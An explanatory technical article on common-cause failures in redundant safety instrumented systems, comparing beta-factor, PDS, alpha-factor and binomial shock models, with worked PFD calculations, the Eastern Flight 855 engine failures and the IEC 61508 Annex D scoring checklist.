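# Common-cause failure in safety instrumented systems: beta-factor models and Bayesian networks compared

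## What are safety instrumented systems and common-cause failures?

A safety instrumented system (SIS) is a set of sensors, logic and final elements, such as valves, that automatically brings an industrial plant to a safe state when the process exceeds set limits. Because any single component can fail, designers often add redundancy by installing two or three that do the same job. A common-cause failure (CCF) is the failure of two or more components from one shared cause, close enough in time to defeat that redundancy. The international standards IEC 61508 (safety-related electronic systems in general) and IEC 61511 (the process industries) require engineers to allow for such failures when they calculate a safety system's reliability.

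### A pressure-protection function from end to end

Easton describes a typical case, a plant meant to inject sour gas into wells. New compressors delivered the gas at a nominal 550 bar, but the wells had a maximum allowable working pressure of 385 to 450 bar. If the ordinary controls let that pressure reach the wells, something else has to shut the line.

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop from a cross-industry group on functional safety, works through a function of this sort. Three pressure transmitters measure the pressure in the pipe and send their readings to a logic solver, a dedicated safety computer. If at least two of the three readings exceed a preset limit, the logic solver switches the solenoid valve fitted to each of two shutdown valves. The solenoid valve typically vents the air or hydraulic fluid that holds the shutdown valve open, and a spring then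 closes it. Closing either shutdown valve stops the flow. Every safety function has this chain of sensor, logic solver and final element, the three components that the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2015) describes.

A component in the chain can fail in two ways. A safe failure shuts the plant down when nothing is wrong, which is expensive but obvious. A dangerous failure leaves the component unable to act. Built-in diagnostics catch some dangerous failures quickly, but the rest stay hidden. For example, a shutdown valve that has stood open for months looks the same whether or not it can still close. Engineers write the rate of these hidden failures as λDU, the dangerous undetected failure rate.

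Technicians find dangerous undetected failures through proof tests, in which they operate the equipment at fixed intervals (often once a year) and repair whatever does not work. Between tests, the probability that a component has failed undetected rises. If these failures occur at a constant rate λDU, the probability at time t after a perfect test is 1 − e^(−λDU·t), which is very close to λDU·t when λDU·t is small. The average over a test interval τ is therefore about λDU·τ/2. This average is the usual measure of the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the probability that the safety function does not act when it is needed.

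In the workshop's data, λDU for one complete valve assembly is 2.1 failures per million hours. With a proof test every 8,760 hours, the average PFD is 0.0000021 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0092, so a single valve would fail to close on roughly one demand in 109. Testing twice a year would halve the average PFD.

The standards sort safety functions by this number into four safety integrity levels (SIL). For low-demand functions, which the plant calls on no more than about once a year, the bands are:

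| SIL | Average PFD | Risk reduction factor (1/PFD) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |

The bands apply to the whole function, which fails if any one stage fails, so the PFDs of the stages add up. In the workshop's example, the transmitters contribute 0.000236, the logic solver 0.0000019 and the valves 0.00105. These figures already include an allowance for shared causes. The total of 0.00129 lies in the SIL 2 band. The valves account for about four fifths of it, and a better logic solver would barely reduce it.

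These totals also depend on how many failures the proof tests find. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance for inspectors at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists several reasons why tests miss failures. Testing would destroy some components, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions, and in other cases would expose workers to toxic or pressurised material. Opening and closing a valve does not show whether it leaks internally when shut, a failure mode that makes up 15% of the valve failures on the workshop's list. When the 61508 Association allowed for incomplete tests at every stage, the PFD of the whole function more than doubled, to 0.00339.

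### Redundancy under independence

Each redundant component, or chain of components, is called a channel. In MooN voting, M of the N channels must work for the safety function to act. The two shutdown valves form a 1oo2 ("one out of two") group. The transmitters vote 2oo3, so no single transmitter can stop production by reading falsely high or block a shutdown by going dead.

Suppose that each channel fails on one demand in 100 and that the channels fail independently, meaning that one channel's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails. Both channels in a 1oo2 group then fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Under this assumption, adding a second valve moves this part of the function from SIL 1 to SIL 3. A 2oo3 group fails if any two of its three channels fail. There are three such pairs, so the probability is about 0.0003. A 2oo2 group needs both channels to work,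 so it fails with a probability of about 0.02, which is worse than a single channel.

It is an extraordinary bargain, and it gets better with every channel. Signoret and Leroy (2020), in *Dependent and Common Cause Failures*, do the same sum for two items that each fail with probability one in a thousand, arrive at one in a million, and call the prospect of reaching any target this way "an illusion". The multiplication is only valid under independence. In general,

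P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

If the second valve fails in one of every ten cases where the first has failed, the joint probability is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, ten times the figure above. The assessor has claimed a redundancy credit (the reduction in failure probability allowed for the additional channel) of a factor of 100, when it should have been 10. This can happen whenever something else affects both valves, even if neither valve affects the other.

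Zio's lecture *Dependent Failures* gives an extreme example. Fourteen parallel components, each unavailable 20% of the time, would all be down together with probability 0.2¹⁴, or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, if they failed independently. Now suppose they all share one power supply that fails with probability 10⁻⁵. The supply is 20,000 times less likely to fail than any one component, so its contribution would be negligible in an assessment of a single component. But the system's failure probability can no longer fall below 10⁻⁵, however many components are added, and that limit is about 60,000 times the probability calculated for the fourteen components alone.

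### Root causes and coupling factors

Engineers have studied common-cause failures for about five decades without agreeing on one definition. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, teaching material by Rausand and Lundteigen from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compares several. Under IEC 61508, the failures must be concurrent and cause the system to fail. The nuclear industry's definition also covers components that fail within a short time of each other, whether or not the system fails.

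There is no sharp limit on how close together failures must occur to count as common-cause. Signoret and Leroy point out that an external event that multiplies failure rates by 100 will look like a common cause, while one that only doubles them will probably pass unnoticed, and there is a continuum between the two. In an SIS, failures can stay hidden until the next proof test, so the test interval is a practical limit. If corrosion seizes one valve in March and its twin in August, and nobody tests either until December, the plant has no working valve from August on. Recent data collection on safety instrumented systems therefore used a window of one year, the most common interval between proof tests.

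A common-cause failure has a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the most basic reason for the failure, which would have to be corrected to prevent a repeat. Examples are a wrong specification, a maintenance error, or stress beyond what the design allows. The coupling factor exposes several components to the same cause, such as a shared design, location, procedure or maintenance team. If one technician calibrates all three pressure transmitters from the earlier example against a reference gauge that reads 20% low, the faulty gauge is the root cause, and the shared technician and gauge are the coupling factor. Voting offers no protection in this case because all three transmitters have the same error.

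Defences can target either the root causes or the coupling between channels. Sturdier components, a controlled environment and better diagnostics make root causes rarer or expose their effects sooner, and they also reduce independent failures. To reduce coupling, designers separate the channels physically or use diversity, which means different makes of equipment or different physical principles of measurement. A lack of separation contributed to the 1974 crash of a DC-10 near Paris, which killed all 346 people on board. A cargo door opened in flight and part of the cabin floor gave way, damaging the redundant control cables, which all ran beneath it. Signoret and Leroy argue that a zone analysis, which examines what could happen to everything in one area, would have revealed the problem.

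Diversity is the more contentious defence. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid it because it makes the plant more complicated and gives maintenance staff more ways to make mistakes. It may also offer less protection than it appears to, since two different instruments can contain the same part.

### Eastern Air Lines Flight 855

The three engines of an airliner are redundant in the same sense as an SIS, though aircraft engines are not an SIS. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) traces one shared cause in unusual detail.

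Each engine of the Lockheed L-1011 had a master chip detector, a magnetic probe in the oil line that caught metal particles, which are an early sign of internal damage. Two O-ring seals stopped oil from leaking around the probe. Eastern's mechanics changed the detectors every few days, and the work card told them to fit new O-rings each time. But the detectors in the foreman's cabinet already had O-rings on, so the mechanics routinely signed for a step they had not done.

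In the early hours of 5 May 1983, the cabinet was empty, so a mechanic took three detectors from the stockroom and gave one to a colleague. Each came in a sealed package with a "serviceable" tag, but none had O-rings, and neither mechanic checked for them. They then turned each engine over for about ten seconds and saw no leak, but Eastern later found that a leak takes about 20 seconds to show.

The aircraft left Miami for Nassau that morning with 172 people on board. About 20 minutes into the flight, a low oil pressure light came on for the No. 2 engine, and the captain shut it down and turned back. Soon the gauges showed no oil in any engine. The crew did not believe them; the captain put the chance of all three engines running out of oil at "one in millions I would think". The flight engineer radioed maintenance to ask whether the gauges shared an electrical source. The crew reasonably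 suspected a common cause but had the wrong one. The No. 3 engine stopped, then No. 1. The aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 feet to 4,000 before the crew restarted No. 2, which its early shutdown had saved from serious damage. They landed at Miami on that engine, and nobody was hurt.

If the failures had been independent, the captain's estimate of their probability would, if anything, have been too high. Eastern estimated that its mechanics had changed more than 100,000 detectors since October 1981, and the NTSB lists twelve earlier incidents with detectors or their seals, none of which shut down more than one engine. That is very roughly one incident per 10,000 changes, so the chance of three independent incidents would be about one in a trillion. But once the first detector from the stockroom had no O-rings, the other two, installed on the same assumption, were almost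 certain to have none either.

The root cause was a working habit of leaving the O-rings to somebody else. The failures were coupled because the work relied on the same stock, the same habit and the same ten-second check, all in one night. Having two mechanics do the work gave no protection, since both trusted the same tags. The same root cause had led to earlier incidents for well over a year, but the airline and the Federal Aviation Administration kept treating them as errors by individual mechanics.

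After the accident, Eastern began issuing detectors with the O-rings packed separately, so that a mechanic had to fit them, and required the leak check to last at least 30 seconds. These measures address the root cause or its detection, whereas servicing the engines on different nights would have addressed the coupling.

### Cascades, shared parts and systematic failures

No pipe or wire between the three engines' oil systems could explain the loss, so O'Connor and Mosleh use Flight 855 as their example of a "soft" dependency in *A General Cause Based Methodology for Analysis of Common Cause and Dependent Failures*. Such a dependency runs through maintenance crews, supervisors and management, and is less tangible than other kinds.

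In a cascading failure, one component's failure causes another to fail. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, the explosion disabled the other tank. Failures can also cascade through a shared load. When one component drops out, the others have to carry more and become more likely to fail, as in the 2003 blackout across the north-eastern United States. In a common-cause failure, something outside the components causes them all to fail, so protecting them from one another does not help.

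The loss of a single power supply feeding two channels is a borderline case. Signoret and Leroy count it as a "tangible" common-cause failure, but an analyst can find the supply on the wiring diagram and include it in the calculation as a separate component with its own failure probability. Causes that nobody has identified, or for which nobody has data, are harder to handle.

Failures are also classed as random or systematic. Random hardware failures come from wear and degradation at unpredictable times, and they are what λDU and the PFD formula above describe. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a fault in design, software, procedure or installation. IADC's *Random Failure*, a drilling-industry lexicon entry that reproduces an ISO technical report, defines a systematic failure as one that occurs with probability 1 under the right conditions. For example, any engine with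 a chip detector and no O-rings will leak. A second, identical channel is a good defence against random wear, because two valves seldom wear out in the same month. It may be no defence against a systematic fault, because the copy has the same fault and usually meets the same conditions. Common-cause failures need not be systematic, though, since an overheated cabinet can disable two sound channels.

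Analysts account for shared causes in two ways. In an implicit, or parametric, model, they represent all the causes together with a ratio, usually the beta factor, which is the fraction of a component's failures that are common-cause failures. In an explicit model, they name each cause, such as a plugged pressure tapping or a bad calibration, and give it its own probability. They can do this with a Bayesian network, a graph in which arrows connect variables and each variable has a probability table.

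## How does the beta-factor model calculate the benefit of redundancy?

The beta-factor model is the simplest parametric model of common-cause failure, and perhaps the most widely used. Fleming (1974) introduced it in the nuclear industry in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*. He divided a component's failure rate into two parts, one for failures that affect the component alone and one for failures that also disable the rest of its redundant group. This split implies a limit on what extra channels can achieve.

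### Splitting the failure rate

If λ is the total failure rate of one channel, the model is

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ,

where (1 − β)λ is the rate of independent failures and βλ is the rate of common-cause failures. Take a shutdown valve with two dangerous undetected failures per million hours and a β of 5%. It has 1.9 independent failures in that time and 0.1 common-cause failures. β is also a conditional probability: given that the valve has failed, there is a 5% chance that the failure is a common-cause one.

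Fleming makes the strong assumption that every common-cause event fails every channel in the group. The calculation then treats shared causes as one extra imaginary component, with failure rate βλ, that the whole group depends on. Redundancy reduces the effect of independent failures but not the effect of this component.

Assessors choose β using expert judgement, a scoring checklist or field data. They often use a separate value, βD, for dangerous failures that the built-in diagnostics detect. These failures matter much less because they last only until somebody repairs them. In the 61508 Association's example from the previous section, shared detected failures account for less than 1% of the valve pair's PFD.

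### The PFD of two valves

Two of these valves form a 1oo2 group. Each has a failure rate λDU of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and technicians test both together once a year, so the test interval τ is 8,760 hours. The PFD of one valve is λDUτ/2, or 8.8 × 10⁻³.

If the valves fail independently, it is tempting to square this number and get 7.7 × 10⁻⁵. That is too low. At time t after the test, each valve has failed with probability λDUt, so both have failed with probability (λDUt)². The average over the interval is

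(1/τ) ∫₀^τ (λDUt)² dt = (λDUτ)²/3.

Squaring the average PFD of one valve gives (λDUτ)²/4 instead. The two results differ because the valves are tested on the same date, so both are most likely to have failed at the same time. Just before the test, each valve is twice as likely as on average to have failed, and the chance that both have failed is four times the squared average. The near-zero chance in the weeks just after a test doesn't fully offset this. The correct figure for an independent pair is therefore 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, a third higher than the squared average, before common cause is included. The 61508 Association's *Reliability*, a guide to fault-tolerant systems, gives the correction factor for N channels that must all fail as 2ᴺ/(N + 1), which is 4/3 for two channels and 2 for three.

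Average downtimes also explain the 3. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* that the first channel to fail stays down for τ/2 on average until the next test, while the second, which fails later in the interval, stays down for only τ/3. Either channel can fail first, at a combined rate of 2λDU, and the other must then fail, at rate λDU, while the first is down. Multiplying the rates and downtimes gives 2λDU × τ/2 × λDU × τ/3, which is again (λDUτ)²/3.

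To include common causes, replace λDU with (1 − β)λDU in this expression and add the PFD of the imaginary shared component:

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λDUτ)²/3 + βλDUτ/2.

With β = 5%, the independent term is 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ and the common-cause term is 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. The total is 5.3 × 10⁻⁴, about five times the figure for independent valves. The 5% of failures that have a common cause contribute more than 80% of this total.

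Such a small fraction can dominate because λDUτ is small (0.0175 here), and the independent term contains its square while the common-cause term contains it only to the first power. The two terms are about equal when β is 2λDUτ/3, or 1.2% for these valves. Better valves or more frequent tests would lower this threshold, so shared causes matter more in systems that are otherwise more reliable.

The 1oo2 formula in IEC 61508-6, which gives guidance on these calculations, has the same structure but adds terms for repair time and detected failures. The 61508 Association used it with a β of 10%, and the common-cause term made up nearly 90% of the resulting PFD for the valves.

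The common-cause term also assumes that the channels fail at the same time. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish shocks, which fail all the channels at once, from increased stress, such as heat or vibration, which fails them over a period. The τ/2 in the formula is right for shocks. But when corrosion seizes the valves months apart, as in the earlier example, the group is unavailable only from the second failure, so the formula somewhat overstates the common-cause contribution.

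### Why a third valve adds so little

The same calculation extends to more valves, any one of which can stop the flow:

| Number of valves | PFD if independent | PFD with β = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

If failures were independent, adding the third valve would make the group 76 times more reliable, but with β = 5% it makes the group only 1.2 times more reliable. The group's PFD cannot fall below the common-cause term, which is β times the PFD of a single valve. The redundancy credit therefore cannot exceed 1/β, which is 20 here, however many channels are added. Two valves already give a credit of 16.5.

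The figure of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ for three independent valves is well beyond SIL 4. But at a β of 5%, adding valves cannot raise this part of the function above SIL 3. Reaching SIL 4 would require a β below about 1.1%.

Testing the valves more often lowers the PFD much more than adding a third valve. Testing both valves every six months halves the common-cause term and quarters the independent one, so the pair's PFD falls to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴.

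A plant can get most of this improvement without extra tests by staggering them, such as by testing one valve in January and the other in July. A failure that affects both valves is then found at the next test of either one, so it lasts three months on average instead of six. The 61508 Association therefore divides the common-cause term by the number of channels. The independent term also falls, because the two valves' probabilities of failure no longer peak at the same time, and the total is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. This only works if technicians who find one valve failed test the other immediately.

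### Multipliers for voting

Fleming's assumption seems less plausible with three or more channels. Suppose that three channels with the valves' failure rate vote 2oo3, as transmitters often do. The failure of any two channels defeats the group, and there are three possible pairs, so the independent term is three times that of a 1oo2 pair. The common-cause term is still βλDUτ/2, and the total is 7.2 × 10⁻⁴. A 1oo3 group has the same common-cause term, even though a shared cause that disabled only two of the three channels would defeat the 2oo3 group and leave the 1oo3 group working.

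The PDS method corrects for this by changing the common-cause term to C × βλDUτ/2, where the multiplier C depends on the voting. PDS is a Norwegian acronym for the reliability of computer-based safety systems. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) report in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* that the method is widely used in Norway's petroleum industry and that the industry association's guideline recommends it.

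An invented failure record shows where the multipliers come from. Suppose that groups of three identical channels, A, B and C, have produced 115 failure events. One channel failed in 111 events, two failed in three events (one event for each possible pair), and all three failed in one event. Each channel has therefore failed 40 times: 37 times alone, twice with one other channel, and once with both.

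*On industrial practices and use of the PDS method* (Lundteigen, 2007) defines β as the probability that a specific second channel fails, given that one has failed. In the record, B failed in two of A's 40 failures, so β is 5%. The parameter β₂ is the probability that the third channel fails, given that two specific ones have. C failed in one of those two cases, so β₂ is 0.5, the value the PDS developers also chose.

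A 1oo3 group fails only in the triple event, once per 40 failures of a channel. That is 2.5%, or half of β, so C is 0.5. A 2oo3 group fails in all four multiple events, which is 10%, or twice β, so C is 2.0. In general, the multipliers are β₂ for 1oo3 and 3 − 2β₂ for 2oo3. Rausand and Lundteigen give the full set:

| | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 5 | N = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1ooN | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
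| 2ooN | – | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3ooN | – | – | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 4ooN | – | – | – | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 5ooN | – | – | – | – | 4.5 |

These values are based on expert judgement. According to Lundteigen, they also assume that each channel after the third has a 0.6 probability of failing once the earlier ones have failed, and that 5% of common-cause events make all channels fail at once.

IEC 61508-6 has its own β multipliers for groups larger than 1oo2, including 1.5 for 2oo3. When the 61508 Association applied this multiplier to the three pressure transmitters in its example, their β rose from 10% to 15% and their PFD from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. The risk reduction factor of the whole function fell only from 777 to 717, because the valves account for most of the function's PFD.

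The choice of multiplier matters more for a 2oo3 group with the valves' failure rate and β = 5%. The PFD is 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ without a multiplier, 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ with the IEC value, and 1.2 × 10⁻³ with the PDS value, which moves the group from the SIL 3 band to SIL 2. For three valves of which one must close, the PDS multiplier instead lowers the PFD to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, half the figure from Fleming's model. Adding the third valve then reduces the PFD by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 1.2 in Fleming's model and 76 if the valves failed independently.

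Using a β from one model in another is risky because the models define it differently. In Fleming's model, β is the probability that when one channel fails, all the others fail too, while in PDS it is the probability that one specific other channel fails too. The two definitions are equivalent for two channels but, as Lundteigen points out, not for three.

### Counting partial failures

No single β in Fleming's model fits the invented record, because the correct value is 2.5% for the 1oo3 group and 10% for the 2oo3 group. The nuclear industry dealt with this problem by adding parameters.

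In the multiple Greek letter model, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) covers in its *Handbook Vol. 1*, β is the probability that a channel's failure involves at least one other channel. The next letter, γ, is the probability that such a shared failure involves at least two others, and a fourth channel adds δ. In the record, three of A's 40 failures were shared, so β is 7.5%, and one of those three involved both other channels, so γ is 1/3. If Q is the total failure probability of one channel, then for a group of three:

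- one specific channel fails alone with probability (1 − β)Q;
- one specific pair fails, and the third channel survives, with probability ½β(1 − γ)Q;
- all three fail together with probability βγQ.

Setting γ to 1 removes the partial failures and restores Fleming's model.

The alpha-factor model has the same content but counts events, where the multiple Greek letter model counts the failures of a given channel. The factor αₖ is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k channels fail. For the record, α₁ is 111/115, α₂ is 3/115 and α₃ is 1/115. Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, give the formula that turns these fractions back into probabilities. For a group of m channels that technicians test together, the probability that k specific channels fail, and no others, is

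Qₖ = k / C(m−1, k−1) × αₖ/αₜ × Q,

where C(m−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose the other k − 1 channels and αₜ = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ. For the triple event this gives 3 × (1/115) ÷ (120/115), or 1/40 of Q, which matches the direct count. If the tests are staggered, the formula is simply αₖQ / C(m−1, k−1), and the same α₃ gives about a third of that probability. An analyst who uses the wrong version is therefore out by a factor of almost three.

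The alpha-factor model is popular largely because it suits the data that plants have. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, point out that records of single components are usually plentiful, while records of joint failures are few. The model lets analysts estimate Q from the first and the alphas from the second.

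But the set of recorded events may be very small. Troffaes and colleagues discuss a group of four components with 36 recorded failure events. Of these, 35 involved one component, one involved two, and none involved three or four. Setting α₃ and α₄ to zero would be reckless, so analysts start from a prior, which works like imaginary events added to the real ones. One published prior adds ten events, nearly all of them single failures, and gives α₄ = 0.001. A uniform prior adds four events, one of each size, and gives α₄ = 0.025.

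Troffaes and colleagues call this variation "somewhat alarming", and it would be in the valve example. For four valves of which one must close, the same failure record would give a common-cause term of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ with the first prior (SIL 4) and 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ with the second (SIL 3). They propose calculating with a range of priors and reporting upper and lower bounds, which shows the variation openly but doesn't reduce it.

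### Lethal and non-lethal shocks

The models so far describe how many channels fail but not the mechanism. In the binomial failure rate model, which Vesely proposed in 1977, shocks hit the whole group at random at a rate ν, and each channel fails in a shock with probability p, independently of the others. A channel's total failure rate is then λᵢ + pν, where λᵢ is its rate of failure from internal causes. The number of channels that fail in one shock follows the binomial distribution, so with three channels, all three fail with probability p³ and exactly two with probability 3p²(1 − p).

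Rausand and Lundteigen work through a group of three with λᵢ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ and ν = 10⁻⁵ per hour, p = 0.2 and yearly tests. With 1oo3 voting, only 0.8% of shocks defeat the group, and the PFD is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. With 2oo3 voting, 10.4% of shocks do, and the PFD is 6.5 × 10⁻³. The voting multipliers are unnecessary here because the difference between the two arrangements comes out of the mechanism itself. (The 2oo3 figure is a little low. It leaves out the shocks that fail only one channel, which add to the independent failures and would bring it to about 7.6 × 10⁻³.)

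These shocks are called non-lethal because a channel can survive them. Analysts can add lethal shocks, which occur at their own rate ω and fail every channel. If all shocks are lethal, the model reduces to Fleming's, and β is ω divided by the total failure rate. With both kinds, the model can describe a plant where vibration occasionally fails one or two channels and a flood would fail all of them.

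Estimating ν is difficult because shocks that fail no channel usually go unrecorded, and in Rausand and Lundteigen's example these make up about half of all shocks. The binomial assumption is also risky. Kelly and Hemphill compared several estimation methods on simulated data and found that the binomial model did best when common-cause failures were extremely rare. But when the failures did not follow its pattern, it could underestimate the true probabilities, which is a worse error in a safety case than overestimating them. The beta-factor estimates were conservative.

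### The same β with different consequences

All these models can give the same result for any two components but different results for larger groups. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) calculates how much they differ. The paper is mainly about when to repair a partly failed network. To compare models of simultaneous failure fairly, it gives six of them, including the lethal-shock and binomial models, the same pairwise β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that also take out one given other component.

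For networks of 30 components, they then calculated the average number that fail together in the first failure event:

| Pairwise β | Lowest of the six models | Highest of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.91 |
| 20% | 1.24 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 1.94 | 15.0 |

The lethal-shock model is always at the low end and the binomial model at the high end. The lethal-shock average is low because most failure events involve only one component, but at a β of 5%, about one event in 570 destroys all 30. The binomial model often produces small clusters of failures, with a negligible chance that a single shock destroys all 30. Lethal shocks are therefore the main concern for a system that can survive on any one component, while the clusters in the binomial model matter more if losing three components would cause the system to fail.

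Safety instrumented systems rarely have 30 channels, but the models already differ at three. The next table gives only the common-cause term for three channels with the valves' failure rate. The pairwise β is 5% throughout, so all three models give the same common-cause term for a pair, 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. The binomial version follows Lagos and Ávila in attributing every failure to shocks, which is an extreme case.

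| Model | 1oo3 | 2oo3 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta factor (lethal shocks only) | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| PDS multipliers | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Binomial (non-lethal shocks only) | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |

The order of the models reverses between the columns, so no model is the cautious choice for both. For 2oo3 the spread is a factor of three, which is tolerable given that the 61508 Association considers it normal for failure rates themselves to vary by up to a factor of three either side of the norm. For 1oo3, the result that matters to someone adding a third valve, the spread is a factor of 20. Lagos and Ávila's comparison consists only of calculations, so it cannot show which model is right for real equipment. Answering that would require records of how many components failed in each event, and data on pairs of components are not enough.

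### What the models have in common

Most of these models require the channels to be interchangeable. Rausand and Lundteigen state this symmetry as three conditions: every channel has the same failure rate, every combination of the same number of failed channels is equally likely, and removing some channels does not change the failure probabilities of the rest. Real groups of channels often don't meet these conditions, most obviously when designers have used diversity as a defence.

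When channels are not identical, analysts usually work around the problem by using the geometric mean of their failure rates. This is reasonable when the rates are similar but can give impossible results when they are not. For example, two devices with rates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ per hour have a geometric mean of 10⁻⁶, so with β = 20% the common-cause rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷. That is twice the total failure rate of the better device, even though common-cause failures are only part of that total. In *Strategies for handling common cause failures in complex safety instrumented systems*, Lilleheier (2010) examined an oil-pressure system that the standard beta-factor model could not describe properly. He preferred Markov analysis, which is flexible but requires the analyst to list every combination of working and failed components and supply a rate for each transition between them.

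Analysts also normally assign each component to a single group. NRC guidance describes such a group as components that have a high potential to fail from the same cause and are usually similar in things like manufacturer, maintenance and environment. But a component can share different coupling factors with different components. A shutdown valve may share its design with the valve next to it, its air supply with a valve on another line, and its maintenance team with the pressure transmitters. If the analyst groups it with the valve next to it, the calculation treats it as independent of everything else. It then adds the PFDs of the sensor and valve stages without accounting for their shared maintenance team.

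The last assumption is that independent and common-cause failures rise and fall together. O'Connor and Mosleh explain in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* that the alpha-factor model relies on an empirical ratio between the two kinds of failure. The beta-factor and multiple Greek letter models do too. An assessor makes this assumption when they take the ratio from other plants and multiply it by the local failure rate.

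Common-cause failures may not fall in proportion to the total failure rate. Suppose a plant replaces its valves with better ones, and the total failure rate halves from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ per hour. With β still at 5%, the calculated common-cause term also halves, from 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. But if the shared failures came from a bad maintenance procedure, the new valves will have just as many of them, so the true term stays at 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ and the true β doubles to 10%. The assessor would then claim a benefit that the plant did not get, and the formula would not reveal the error because it combines all the shared causes into one number. Ma and colleagues favour a variant with separate alpha factors for each coupling factor, partly for this reason.

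## What do IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 require, and where does beta come from?

Both standards require assessors to allow for common-cause failures, but neither prescribes a value of β. Assessors usually derive one from a scored checklist in Annex D of IEC 61508-6, which is only guidance.

### How SIL verification works

Before engineers design a safety function, they analyse the plant's risks and decide which SIL the function needs. SIL verification is the later check that the design achieves that SIL. IEC (2025) summarises the check in a draft of the third edition of Part 6.

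For random hardware failures, the design must have enough hardware fault tolerance and a low enough PFD. Hardware fault tolerance is the number of failures the hardware can have and still perform the function (one for a 1oo2 pair of valves, none for a single valve). The assessor adds up the PFD stage by stage, as in the earlier pressure-protection example. β enters only the PFD calculation, in the common-cause term of each redundant stage.

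IEC accepts that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". Instead, the plant must use competent staff, follow prescribed design and management techniques that become stricter with the SIL, and have an independent team assess the result. If it meets all these requirements, it may claim the target. So a PFD in the SIL 3 band is not enough on its own for a pair of valves to qualify for SIL 3.

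Under the standard, a function that relies on a single safety system also cannot normally have a target PFD below 10⁻⁵, because IEC doubts that complex systems can do better at present. The PFD of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ calculated earlier, which assumed three independent valves, would therefore be hard to claim even if that assumption were true.

Standards distinguish normative text, which users must follow to claim compliance, from informative text, which gives advice. Part 2 contains the normative requirement to include common-cause failures in the calculation. Annex D of Part 6 is informative and allows other methods, for example where a plant has failure data that support a more accurate β. An assessor can therefore use an alpha-factor model or a Bayesian network and still comply, but has to justify the choice more fully than if they used the Annex D method.

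### Which failures Annex D covers

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a late draft of the first edition, sets out the method in full, but the method covers only common-cause failures of hardware. The β-factor model relates these failures to the rate of random hardware failure, which cannot reflect the complexity of the software. IEC therefore leaves software faults to the design requirements in Part 3 and warns readers not to treat the result as an overall failure rate.

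Annex D includes design and specification mistakes, along with stresses such as heat, among the possible causes of hardware common-cause failures. β therefore accounts for some systematic failures, although the standard does not otherwise quantify them.

IEC also recognised that shared failures need not rise and fall with the total failure rate, the weakness discussed in the previous section. The draft calls the justification for any direct relationship "tenuous", but reports that the two are correlated in practice and suggests two reasons. Hardware that fails often needs more repairs, tests and recalibration, each of which gives technicians another chance to make the same mistake on every channel. Such hardware also tends to have more components, which makes it harder to understand and its design faults harder to find. Both reasons are plausible for a poorly designed system, but neither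 implies that shared failures are proportional to the total failure rate.

### Questions and scores

The assessor scores the sensors, the logic and the final elements separately, because they work in different conditions. A logic solver usually sits in a controlled room, while a transmitter may be outside on a pipe. The draft has 39 questions in eight groups, some of which apply only to logic or only to field devices (sensors and final elements). Each "yes" earns a fixed number of points, often divided between two columns, X and Y. For field devices, the highest possible scores are:

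| Group | Typical question | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Do the channels' signal cables follow separate routes? | 6 | 4 |
| Diversity and redundancy | Do the sensors use different physical principles? | 18.5 | 1.5 |
| Complexity, design and experience | Has the same hardware run for over five years in similar conditions? | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Assessment and feedback | Did design reviews consider common-cause failures? | 0.5 | 9.5 |
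| Procedures | Do technicians stagger maintenance of the channels? | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Competence and training | Do maintainers have training in common-cause failures? | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Environmental control | Does the plant restrict access to the equipment? | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Environmental testing | Has the equipment passed tests for heat, vibration and other influences? | 10 | 10 |
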